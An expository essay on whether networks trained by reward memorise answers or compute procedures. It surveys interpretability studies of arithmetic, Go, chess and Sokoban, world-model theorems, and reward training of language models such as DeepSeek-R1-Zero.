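Many people prefer A to B and D to C. Let u₁ and u₅ be the rewards for $1 million and $5 million, and let the reward for winning nothing be 0. Preferring A to B requires u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.89u₁, or 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅. Preferring D to C requires 0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁, so no choice of rewards satisfies both inequalities.

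Combining several goals into a single reward can also rule out a compromise between them. Suppose one policy scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, a second scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and a third scores 4 for each. If the reward is a weighted average of the two scores, one of the first two policies always gets at least 5, while the third gets 4. Peter Vamplew and colleagues used problems of this kind in their 2022 reply, "Scalar reward is not enough", to argue for keeping several rewards separate. A designer could instead give a reward at the end equal to the lower of the two scores, so that the third policy would win, but someone has to know in advance which compromise they want.

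These are serious limits on what a designer can ask for, but they do not show that an agent with a single reward would lack intelligence. A machine that collected pebbles could learn to accurately predict the choices of people with Allais's preferences, even if no reward could give it those preferences.

### How much experience would be enough?

Even if reward is enough in principle, it may not be enough for any learner that people can build. Silver and his co-authors explicitly offered no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. Alexander imagines an agent that knows nothing and receives typed questions such as "What is 1 + 1?". It gives its first correct answer by luck after millions of turns and needs billions more to work out the pattern. Reward is eventually enough for this agent, but it learns too slowly to be taught this way in practice.

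Games make such large numbers practical. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training, about 300 times as many as a person would play at ten a day for forty years. It finished in nine hours because 5,000 chips generated the games in parallel. A machine that learns from conversations or handling real objects cannot speed up the people or objects, so it needs a good simulator, many copies of itself or a much better way of learning.

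Better learning methods have reduced the amount of play needed. MuZero's best Atari results took 20 billion frames per game, over ten years of play at normal speed. A version that searched its old games again needed only 200 million, about 39 days, and still reached a median score more than seven times that of the human testers. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues at Tsinghua University built EfficientZero, which practised each of 26 games for only two hours and roughly matched the human testers' median. One of their main changes was to train the program's model to predict the internal state that the next screen would produce. This training gives the program something to learn from at every step, even when the score does not change, and the results were much worse without it. The reward still determined EfficientZero's goal, but much of what the program learned came from the screen images.

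## 2017–2026: do trained networks store answers or compute them?

A game record shows how well a trained network plays, but not how it chooses its moves. From about 2017, researchers developed ways to find out whether a network looks up its moves or computes them. Their results bear directly on the third premise of the old argument, that training produces something closer to a vast lookup table than to a procedure.

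### What would count as evidence

The simplest way to test whether a network adds two-digit numbers or looks up stored answers is to give it sums that did not occur in training. A plain table of answers would fail this test. A network that passes may still not be adding, because it could blend the stored answers to similar sums, as in the similarity-weighted memory that Welch had in mind.

Researchers can also look inside a network for variables that match the steps of a procedure. To add 47 and 35, the school method adds 7 and 5, writes down 2 and carries 1. If some part of the network is active exactly when there is a carry, the network may be using this method. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the variable from the network's internal numbers. Probes can mislead, because a network may contain information that it never uses, and a large probe may compute the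 variable itself.

The most convincing test is to change the variable and watch the output. If the network uses the carry to compute 47 + 35, setting the carry to 0 should change its answer from 82 to 72. That particular error would not be expected if the network had stored its answers.

### Networks that memorise

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed how much a network can store. They took a standard set of 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, gave each photograph a random label, and trained ordinary image networks on them. The networks learned all 50,000 labels but did no better than chance on new photographs, because the labels followed no pattern. A random choice among ten labels carries about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), so the parameters must have held at least 166,000 bits of memorized information. When trained on the true labels, the same networks classified most new photographs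 correctly.

A perfect score on the training examples is therefore no evidence that a network has learned a procedure. However, the experiment does not show that networks memorise when there is a pattern to find. Devansh Arpit and colleagues found in the same year that networks trained on a mixture of true and random labels learn the patterns first and the exceptions later.

Mor Geva and colleagues looked for storage inside a language model in 2021. They studied its feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a transformer, the usual architecture for language models. Such a layer calculates

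output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = max(0, x · kᵢ)

Here x is the layer's input, each k is a list of input weights and each v is a list of output weights. Geva and colleagues interpret each k as a key and each v as the memory it retrieves. If x matches k₁ with a strength of 2, k₂ with a strength of 0.5, and no other key, the output is 2v₁ + 0.5v₂. The researchers sampled 160 keys and collected the training texts that activated each one most strongly. They asked people to look for patterns shared by each key's texts, and the people found at least one pattern for every key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

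These layers combine many stored items rather than simply returning one. A typical input activated hundreds of keys in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every single memory in it. The formula is also too flexible to show whether a network stores answers or computes them. The small recurrent network that detects an odd number of yeses clearly follows a procedure, yet its two threshold units can also be described as two keys with their memories.

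Arithmetic in language models falls somewhere between storing answers and computing them. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues traced the parts of several models that produce answers to short sums. They found many neurons that each apply a crude rule, rather than the method taught in school. One neuron responds when the result lies between 4 and 6, and raises the scores of "5", "05" and "005". Suppose that for 47 + 38 one neuron raises the scores of answers in the eighties, another those of answers ending in 5, and a third those of odd numbers. No single rule determines the sum, but together they give 85 the highest score. Disabling the neurons whose rules applied to a particular sum reduced the model's accuracy on it much more than disabling the same number of other neurons.

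A model of this kind uses rules to arrive at 85 instead of looking up a stored answer. But it has no single method that guarantees a correct answer to the next sum, and it will fail wherever the rules favor a wrong one.

### A blind spot in Go

KataGo is a Go program built on AlphaZero's method, and it plays far better than any person. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat it. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although amateurs could beat the opponent.

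The attacking program let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring from outside. In Go, a connected group dies when it has no empty points next to it. KataGo consistently overrated the ring's safety until it was too late to save the stones. People can learn this strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without help from a computer.

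A hand-written routine for counting a group's empty neighbours takes a few lines and works for any shape, including a ring. KataGo's network had evidently learned something that matches this routine on shapes common in self-play but differs from it on rare ones. More search did not remove the fault, because the search relied on the network's evaluations of the positions it reached.

Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in 2024: training KataGo on positions from the attack, training it over several rounds against new attackers, and replacing its convolutional network with a transformer. Each gave some protection against the original attack, but newly trained attackers still won most of their games against all three. The transformer's failure suggests that convolution, which passes information only between nearby points, does not fully explain the weakness.

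The failure is strong evidence that the network lacks a sound general procedure, but weaker evidence that it stores answers, because a hand-written program with a bug can also work on familiar cases and fail on strange ones.

### A store of programs

François Chollet, whose definition of intelligence emphasises learning new skills efficiently, has given the most developed version of the storage view. His textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes a trained network as a large adjustable curve fitted to data, and therefore as a kind of database. In his account, a language model's database holds facts and millions of small text-processing programs, and the prompt works like an address for retrieving them. If someone asks how to sort a list and wants the answer in the style of a pirate, the model retrieves a fact about sorting and then a program for changing style.

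The database is interpolative, which means that points between two stored items also yield usable results. "Like a buccaneer" lands near "like a pirate" and gives a similar answer. This is how Chollet explains why a network can handle new inputs that lie near its training data. He calls this local generalisation and contrasts it with the extreme generalisation of people, who can handle situations they have not prepared for. In his view, networks trained by reward have the same limits as other networks, and so do insects, whose behaviour is hard-wired by evolution.

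One of his best examples is a trick question. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same. The version with one kilo of each is common on the web, and the model apparently retrieved the answer to that version.

Chollet also makes two stronger claims. He writes that language models are helpless when a problem has no direct equivalent in their training data, and that no model at the time could solve a small visual puzzle he gives as an example. Later results count against the first claim. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test that Chollet designed from puzzles of this sort, reported in "Claude Opus 5" (July 2026) that the model of that name had scored 97.5% on the test's first version. Such models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they do more than look up a single point on a fixed curve.

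He also claims that networks are poorly suited to step-by-step logic. He says that a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums gets very high accuracy but never learns the exact method, because a chain of smooth transformations cannot easily express carrying. The bag of crude rules in the language models fits this description well, but the description does not hold for every network or every kind of addition.

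### A procedure for addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out in full how small transformers learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Their main network used a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 50 = 150 − 113 = 37. It trained on about 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible sums.

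The network turns each number into an angle. If the full circle represents 113, then 100 corresponds to 318.6° and 50 to 159.3°. Together they make 477.9°, which is one full turn plus 117.9°, the angle for 37. The network never adds the angles directly. It holds their sines and cosines, and combines them with the rules

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

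The network scores each candidate answer c as cos(A + B − C), where C is the angle for c. The right answer scores 1, and any other scores less. But if the right answer is 37, then 38 is only 3.2° away and scores 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1.

The network solves this problem by using several circles at once, and on some of them a step from one number to the next covers a much larger angle. One of the networks used steps 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large as the basic 3.2°. For the candidate 38, the five cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to about −2.0. For the correct answer, 37, every cosine is 1 and the total is 5. Since 113 is a prime number, no wrong answer can make all five cosines equal to 1.

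Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account with every kind of evidence described above. The network got nearly every untrained sum right, and its internal numbers were sines and cosines of the expected angles. Its performance collapsed when they removed those frequencies from its calculations, while removing everything else did little harm.

Early in training, the same network worked as a lookup table, answering the sums it had practised correctly and failing on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply, a delayed change known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured the two mechanisms separately and found that the change inside the network was gradual. The network first memorised the practised sums, then slowly built the circular method alongside the memorised answers, and finally removed those answers. Training also penalised large parameters, which favoured the circular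 method because it needs less total weight than thousands of separate answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) adds that the memorised answers at first act as noise that hides the circular method, so accuracy on new sums rises only as the network removes them.

Whether the same architecture stores answers or computes them can therefore change over time, and it also depends on the conditions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports from earlier work that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism for the same task, and that simpler networks used far more frequencies than transformers did. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains the choice of frequencies as a lottery in which the random starting parameters give some frequencies a head start.

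The task is artificial, and the networks learned it from correct answers rather than reward. The result refutes the claim that a network cannot learn an exact procedure, but it does not show that large networks usually do.

### Looking ahead in chess

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues switched off the hand-written search in Leela Chess Zero to test whether its network considers future moves on its own. They picked tactical puzzles that have one best line of play and are hard to judge without looking ahead.

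Researchers copied a chess network's internal numbers for one square from a slightly altered position into the original one, and measured how much its choice of move changed. The effect was unusually large for squares where later moves of the best line would land, even before any of those moves had been played. Disabling particular components that link these squares also made the network's choice of move worse. In puzzles that the network solved, a simple probe could read off the player's best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

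Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives, as a search does. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) presents evidence that the network considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far ahead it looks varies greatly with the position.

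Look-ahead does not always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles for which the network finds the solution in its middle layers but drops it before the output. It attributes these failures to learned preferences that override the look-ahead. A strong preference for keeping the queen, for example, might have this effect. So the network contains both something like calculation and something like stored judgements, and either can determine the move.

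Leela's network is not a clean test of reward learning, though, because its training targets came from a hand-written search. This gave it many examples of look-ahead results to imitate.

### A Sokoban player trained by reward

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a warehouse worker must push boxes onto marked targets. The worker can push a box but not pull it, so a box in a corner is stuck there. One careless push early on may make the puzzle impossible, so a good player has to think ahead.

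Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on this game at DeepMind by reward alone. It had no simulator, no search program and no solutions to copy. It received 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for each box that it pushed onto a target and −1 for each that it pushed off, and lost 0.01 at every step. The learning rule was a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly:

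θ ← θ + α · (g − v) · ∇ log π(a)

Here θ are the parameters, π(a) is the probability the network gave to its action, g is the reward that followed, and v is the reward it had predicted. If the network predicted 5 and got 8, the rule makes the action more likely, in proportion to the difference of 3.

The architecture is a stack of three recurrent layers. Each layer keeps a grid of numbers with the same layout as the board, and updates the numbers for a square using those of its immediate neighbours. The network runs through the stack three times before every move, and its internal state carries over to the next move. Guez and colleagues designed this structure, but nothing in it describes boxes, walls or plans.

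After a billion steps the network solved 99% of levels it had never seen. Storage alone could hardly explain this, because there are about 24 trillion ways to place the four boxes, their targets and the worker in a level's 8 by 8 interior, even without inner walls. Networks with a built-in structure for planning did worse, and one solved 84%.

Guez and colleagues then looked for three signs of planning in the network's behaviour:

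- **New situations.** The network had practised with four boxes. With seven, its success rate fell by only 3.5 percentage points, while that of an earlier system with a built-in simulator fell by 34.
- **Little experience.** When they trained on only 10,000 levels, the network did 6.5 points worse on new levels than on practised ones. A smaller network did 33.5 points worse. If the larger network had used its extra capacity to memorise levels, the gap should have grown.
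- **Time to think.** When they made the network stand still for up to ten steps at the start, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. It received no new information during the wait, so it must have been using the time to compute.

These signs come from the network's behavior, and a sophisticated set of habits might produce the same behavior. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained a network of the same design for 250 million steps and examined its internal workings.

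Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan for Sokoban would consist of small facts about individual squares. For each square, they asked from which direction the worker would next step onto it and in which direction a box would next leave it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. They trained probes to predict these answers from the 32 numbers that a layer holds for that square. Each probe had only 160 parameters, too few to work out a solution of its own.

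The probes did much better than similar ones given the board instead of the network's internal state. Adding the neighbouring squares' numbers helped very little, so the network stores the information about each square in that square's own numbers. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed paths from boxes to targets.

The paths also grew over time, several at once, extending forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met. This resembles bidirectional search, an efficient method programmers use when they know both the start and the goal. In some levels the network first drew an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. During five steps of forced waiting, the arrows became steadily better predictions of the worker's later actions.

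A further experiment tested whether the network used its waiting time to search. Bush and colleagues built levels with a box and a target at the far end of a corridor. Another box stood by a target at the entrance, and pushing it in too early would block the way. With a corridor of length 2, the network solved at least half of the levels without waiting. To do as well, it had to wait two steps for length 10 and three for length 14. A longer corridor would slow a search that spreads backwards from the far end, but not a stored reaction to the entrance.

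To find out whether the arrows control the worker, Bush and colleagues changed them. A probe scores each answer by multiplying the 32 numbers g by a list of weights w and adding up the results. If they add w to g, the score becomes

w · (g + w) = w · g + |w|²

so it always rises. In this way they could write "never" on squares of the shortest route and an arrow at the start of a longer one. They tried this on 200 levels in which the worker could take a short or a long path, and on 200 in which a box could. Without interference the network took the short one. The table shows how often it solved the level by the long route instead, and how often random changes of the same size had that effect.

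| Layer changed | Worker takes long path | Random change | Box takes long route | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Changes to the worker's path succeeded almost every time. Changes to the box's route were less reliable, especially in the first layer, and the random changes had widely varying results. But the successful changes affected how the network played the rest of the level, not just its next step. The network failed every level in another set of corridor levels when it had no extra time to compute, but adding the missing part of the plan often let it succeed at once.

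The arrows also appeared at about the point in training when the network began to benefit from waiting. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues had trained a similar network and found that this benefit emerged within the first 70 million steps. It then kept growing for hard levels but shrank for medium ones, perhaps because the network learned to solve those without the extra time.

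*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) later described part of the mechanism. It reports that particular sets of internal numbers represent movement in each direction, and that small grids of learned weights extend a path from one square to the next. A path's strength helps determine whether the network keeps it or replaces it with a competing path. The grids serve as a model of the game because they encode which square a push leads to.

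This is the strongest evidence against comparing trained networks to lookup tables. Training on reward alone turned a general-purpose network into one that works out a plan and acts on it. Its designers had called it model-free, which describes how the network was trained better than what it learned to do.

When Bush and colleagues opened a shorter route by removing a wall during play, the network sometimes kept to its old plan. Sokoban also suits this kind of search unusually well, because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start from. The result depended heavily on the grid-shaped layers, and a network without them solved only 74% of the levels. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they left open whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic world.

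### Must a capable agent contain a model of the world?

A DeepMind theorem suggests that something like the Sokoban result is unavoidable. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who can observe how a sufficiently competent agent chooses between goals can work out how its world behaves.

Suppose that pressing a button lights a lamp 30% of the time, but a researcher doesn't know this. She asks an agent to press the button 100 times and gives it a choice of two goals: the lamp lights at most 20 times, or it lights more than 20 times. The agent has to commit to a goal with its first action. A competent agent picks "more than 20". She then repeats the test with 25, 35, 40 and so on. The agent switches to "at most" somewhere near 30, and she can infer the probability from that switch without looking inside the agent. By repeating this for every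 situation and action, she can recover a complete model of the world.

In the theorem, P is the true probability of some result of an action, and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices. The agent can handle goals with up to n steps in sequence, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the lamp, P is 0.3. If the agent achieves 90% of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.22 for goals of 11 steps, 0.07 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001 steps. An agent that succeeds at longer goals must embody a more accurate model.

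The proof assumes that the world has finitely many states, that its probabilities do not change, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it sees the state completely. The agent must also take goals as an input and always respond to the same history and goal in the same way. The theorem does not cover DQN, which was trained to maximize one score in one game. It also does not cover an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can extract even a rough model of the world from the choices of such an agent, however well it performs.

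They also ran a small experiment in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The model they extracted was still accurate on average, and its error shrank as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This is right in that a general agent must have acquired the information in a model, even if its designers call it model-free. But the theorem does not establish how the agent stores or uses this information. It applies to every architecture, including an impossibly large table with one entry for each history and goal. The lamp test would recover the same 30% from the table. Researchers still need probes and interventions like those for Sokoban to show that an agent computes its plans from a model.

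*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to worlds that an agent sees only in part. It also shows that the theorem holds for much less general agents. But it points out that the goals in the original proof test whether the agent can tell which of two events is more likely, as with the lamp, rather than whether it can navigate intelligently. Hidden facts are also a problem, because if all states look the same to the agent, its best behaviour may not depend on the probabilities, and then nobody can recover them from that behaviour.

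*World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if an agent falls short on some set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as competent. An observer who sees only the agent's behaviour on those goals could not tell whether it has a wrong model or pursues its goals badly.

### Policies for a whole planning domain

Schoppers had shown that variables can keep a universal plan small. In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2023, reposted December 2025), Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner asked whether reward learning can find such plans.

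They chose ten families of planning problems and trained on small ones. In the blocks world, training used four to seven blocks and the tests used eight to twenty. The policy receives the goal and the facts that are currently true, such as "A is on B", and scores each situation it could reach in one move. It uses a graph neural network, in which each object has its own list of numbers and exchanges messages with related objects. The same parameters apply to every object, so they act like Schoppers's variables and let the network accept any number of blocks.

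In the better of two versions, the policies solved all 147 test problems in six of the families, including all 49 about blocks, even though seventeen blocks can form 17!, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁴, different towers. For towers, at least, training produced the kind of compact plan that Ginsberg had doubted was possible.

In the other four families, the policies solved 46 of 73 problems. Ståhlberg and colleagues looked for the causes instead of trying other learning rules, and their diagnosis is the most useful part of the study.

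One of these families, Logistics, involves moving packages between cities by truck and aeroplane. To determine whether a package has reached the right city, the network must link the package to a vehicle, the vehicle to a place and the place to a city. This type of network cannot express that combination of relations, however much it is trained. When Ståhlberg and colleagues added the missing information to the description of each situation, the success rate rose from 36% to 91%.

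The rest of the trouble came from the reward, which favoured the shortest solution. Finding the shortest solution in Logistics is so hard that probably no compact policy can do it in every case, a kind of limit Jonsson and Bäckström had studied. A simple policy can still find good solutions. After Ståhlberg and colleagues changed the objective to favour reaching the goal without going in circles, the policy solved every test problem, with solutions only 11% longer than the best.

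In a third case, the learner had seen too few hopeless situations. A worker has to collect spanners on a one-way walk to some loose nuts, so he cannot go back for one he has missed. Estimating the value of each situation more exactly fixed the problem.

People still described every problem in a logical language and told the policy which situations each action could lead to. Each family also needed its own training. *GADAR* (2026) examines whether a learned policy can generalise from one planning domain to another.

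### Policies written as programs

Reward can also train a program in the ordinary sense of the word. In 2018 Abhinav Verma and colleagues trained a neural network by reward to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for a short program that behaved like it. The programs consisted of conditions and simple formulas, such as steering towards the middle of the road in proportion to the car's distance from it. They drove more slowly than the network but could finish laps on unfamiliar tracks where the network crashed. Several later studies comparing programs with networks reached similar conclusions.

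Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and Zilles (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, re-examined four such studies and found the comparisons unfair. The programs had often received only a few relevant measurements, while the networks received every measurement. The networks had also learned from rewards that encouraged risky behaviour. When Rajabpour and colleagues gave simpler networks the same few measurements, or changed the reward to favour careful driving, the networks generalised as well as the programs. Much of the programs' apparent advantage had therefore come from their designers' decisions about which measurements to omit.

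Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to have an advantage on some tasks, and want researchers to test them on those tasks. Their example is a task that needs a stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first. Suppose a robot has to open a series of boxes, each inside the last, and then close them in reverse order. A program with a stack can do this for three boxes or three thousand with the same few instructions. A network with a fixed number of units and limited precision will be unable to keep track of the boxes beyond some depth, even if it learns the right method for the depths it trains on.

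## 2022–2026: language models trained by reward

Large language models fit neither of the two original designs, because nobody writes their behaviour as instructions and reward training builds on what the models can already do.

### Prediction first, reward second

Training starts with text that people wrote, trillions of words of it for the largest models. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network, usually a transformer, gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce

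−log p(next token)

If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris", the penalty is 0.69 if the network gave "Paris" a probability of 50%, and 0.11 if it gave 90%. Training to reduce this penalty produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly. If someone types a question, the model may answer it, or it may add more questions, because lists of questions are also common on the web.

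Reward comes in the second stage of training. For InstructGPT, published in 2022, OpenAI had people rank several answers to the same request and trained a second network to predict their rankings. That network's predictions served as the reward. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but no such training. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, which it released that November.

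AlphaGo's policy network had also imitated people before it learned from reward, but it could learn only Go from records of Go games, while text covers most subjects that people care about. Lenat had thought that people would have to enter millions of facts before a program could learn by reading. Language models picked up a great deal of knowledge without that data entry, just by predicting text. This knowledge lets them get some answers right, and training can then reward those answers. A network with random parameters would almost never write a correct proof by chance, so it would get too little reward to learn from, as DQN did in Montezuma's Revenge.

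### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually detailed account of the second stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reward directly to a base model without first showing it worked solutions. The researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model would try. Each training step went like this:

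1. The model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. A short template told it to write out its reasoning before the final answer and to mark off the two parts.
2. Hand-written rules scored every answer. In mathematics they compared the final answer with the known one, and in programming they ran the code on test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, depended on the format.
3. The training program compared the 16 rewards for each question and gave an answer with reward r an "advantage" of A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
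4. It then changed the parameters to make the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of the other answers less likely. It limited the size of each change and applied a small penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the model.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and all have the correct format, the mean for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success on a hard question has a larger effect. DeepSeek's method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), resembles the learning rule for the Sokoban network, except that it uses the group's average instead of a predicted reward.

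The model generated about 5.3 million answers during 10,400 training steps. Its average score on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The score reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each problem. Both 77.9% and 86.7% are well above the average human competitor's score.

The answers also grew longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model rechecked its work and tried other approaches, and the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. In one answer about nested square roots, it stopped partway, wrote that it had reached an "aha moment" and started again from the original equation. DeepSeek took this as a sign that the model was finding new ways to reason. Zichen Liu and colleagues found later in 2025 that the base model already wrote such remarks, so the habit did not originate in reward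 training.

Turing's point about how little a reward can convey applies here. At one bit each, the rewards for 5.3 million answers carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes. The base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. R1-Zero cannot have learned much mathematics from the reward that was missing from that text, though it could also discover things by working on problems.

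R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the product version, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, more training by imitation, and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly lowered the model's performance.

### Does reward add ability or select it?

R1-Zero's results are compatible with two explanations. Reward may have taught the model to solve new problems, or it may have taught the model to produce reliably what the base model could already produce occasionally. To separate the two, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave both kinds of model many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p at each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

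pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems, A and B, on 2% of attempts. After reward training, it solves A 90% of the time and B never. Its average score on one attempt has risen from 2% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving each at least once, while the trained model still solves only A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The reward-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its reward-trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also read the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest questions it had solved in a set of school problems. They found at least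 one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the questions, so lucky guesses do not explain the result. The base models could also plausibly have written the reward-trained models' solutions. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did extend what a model could solve.

Part of the loss came from training for too long on problems the model could already solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training and found that some became solvable for the first time, but the total still fell because the model lost the ability to solve a larger number. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found that hard problems extended a model's abilities most, but that long training on them made it forget how to solve easier ones. They reproduced the effect with networks that recognised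 handwritten digits. Reward training narrowed the range of digits a previously trained network could recognise, but did not do so for a network that started with random parameters.

The effect of reward also depends on the choice of problems. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small language models from scratch so that they knew exactly what was in the training data. They first trained the models on word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. On new problems in that range, reward improved the first attempt but not the success rate over 128 attempts. Rewarding the models on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which they could solve only occasionally, raised the success rate over 128 attempts on longer problems by up to 42%. Reward also carried a skill over to an unfamiliar setting, such as a different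 story around the same arithmetic, if about 1% of the earlier training had included that setting, but not if only 0.1% had. Yue and colleagues had mostly tested mathematics and programming, which are common in base models' training data, so both sets of results can be right.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) gives the clearest example of a model learning a new procedure through reward. The model first learned to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time. If the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", it can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". The researchers then gave it strings too long to solve step by step within its 256-token limit, and rewarded it only for ending on the right letter in the right format. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts. After reward training, it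 could reliably solve problems like these within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps and write "bae → a" directly, which no training example had shown.

A wrong shortcut could also have earned the reward if it happened to end on the right letter. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain why the model mostly avoided such shortcuts. Suppose an invalid step appears in 2 of 4 successful answers and 9 of 12 failed ones. With the advantages calculated above, the step's total is 2 × 1.73 − 9 × 0.58, or about −1.7, so GRPO makes it less likely. A simpler method that only imitates successful answers makes the step more likely, and that method did produce many invalid steps. The experiment is limited because the base model already knew the long route and mainly lacked room for it. But people also advance in mathematics by turning several steps into one, so it would be odd to say the model had learned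 nothing new.

GRPO cannot learn anything from a problem on which every attempt fails, since every advantage is then 0. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a teacher to address this. In each of three rounds, they found 20 problems near the limit of what the model could do, showed it worked solutions, and then resumed reward training. Over 256 attempts, the average success rate of five models was 9.8 percentage points above that of the base models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by half a point. Turing had also wanted his child machines to have an "unemotional" channel, because reward alone could not teach them enough.

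Studies of the models' internals have not settled how much reward training changes them. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that became important to a model's reasoning only during reward training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reward training changed the models' final output probabilities but not their internal representation of arithmetic errors. The two studies measured different things, so their findings don't directly contradict each other.

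Whether reward adds an ability can be judged only for a stated number of attempts. On logic alone, one could argue that reward adds nothing, because a language model gives every possible text some probability above 0 and so can, in a sense, already write every proof. By that standard, a program that types tokens at random can write every proof too. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, it would write a particular 100-token proof once in 10⁵⁰⁰ attempts, so a model that writes the proof in 16 attempts has clearly gained an ability. For practical numbers of attempts, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that whether reward adds an ability depends on the base model, the task and the length of training.

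### Why writing out the steps matters

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it has the same number of steps to produce the next token whether the question is easy or hard. This limits what it can work out before it answers.

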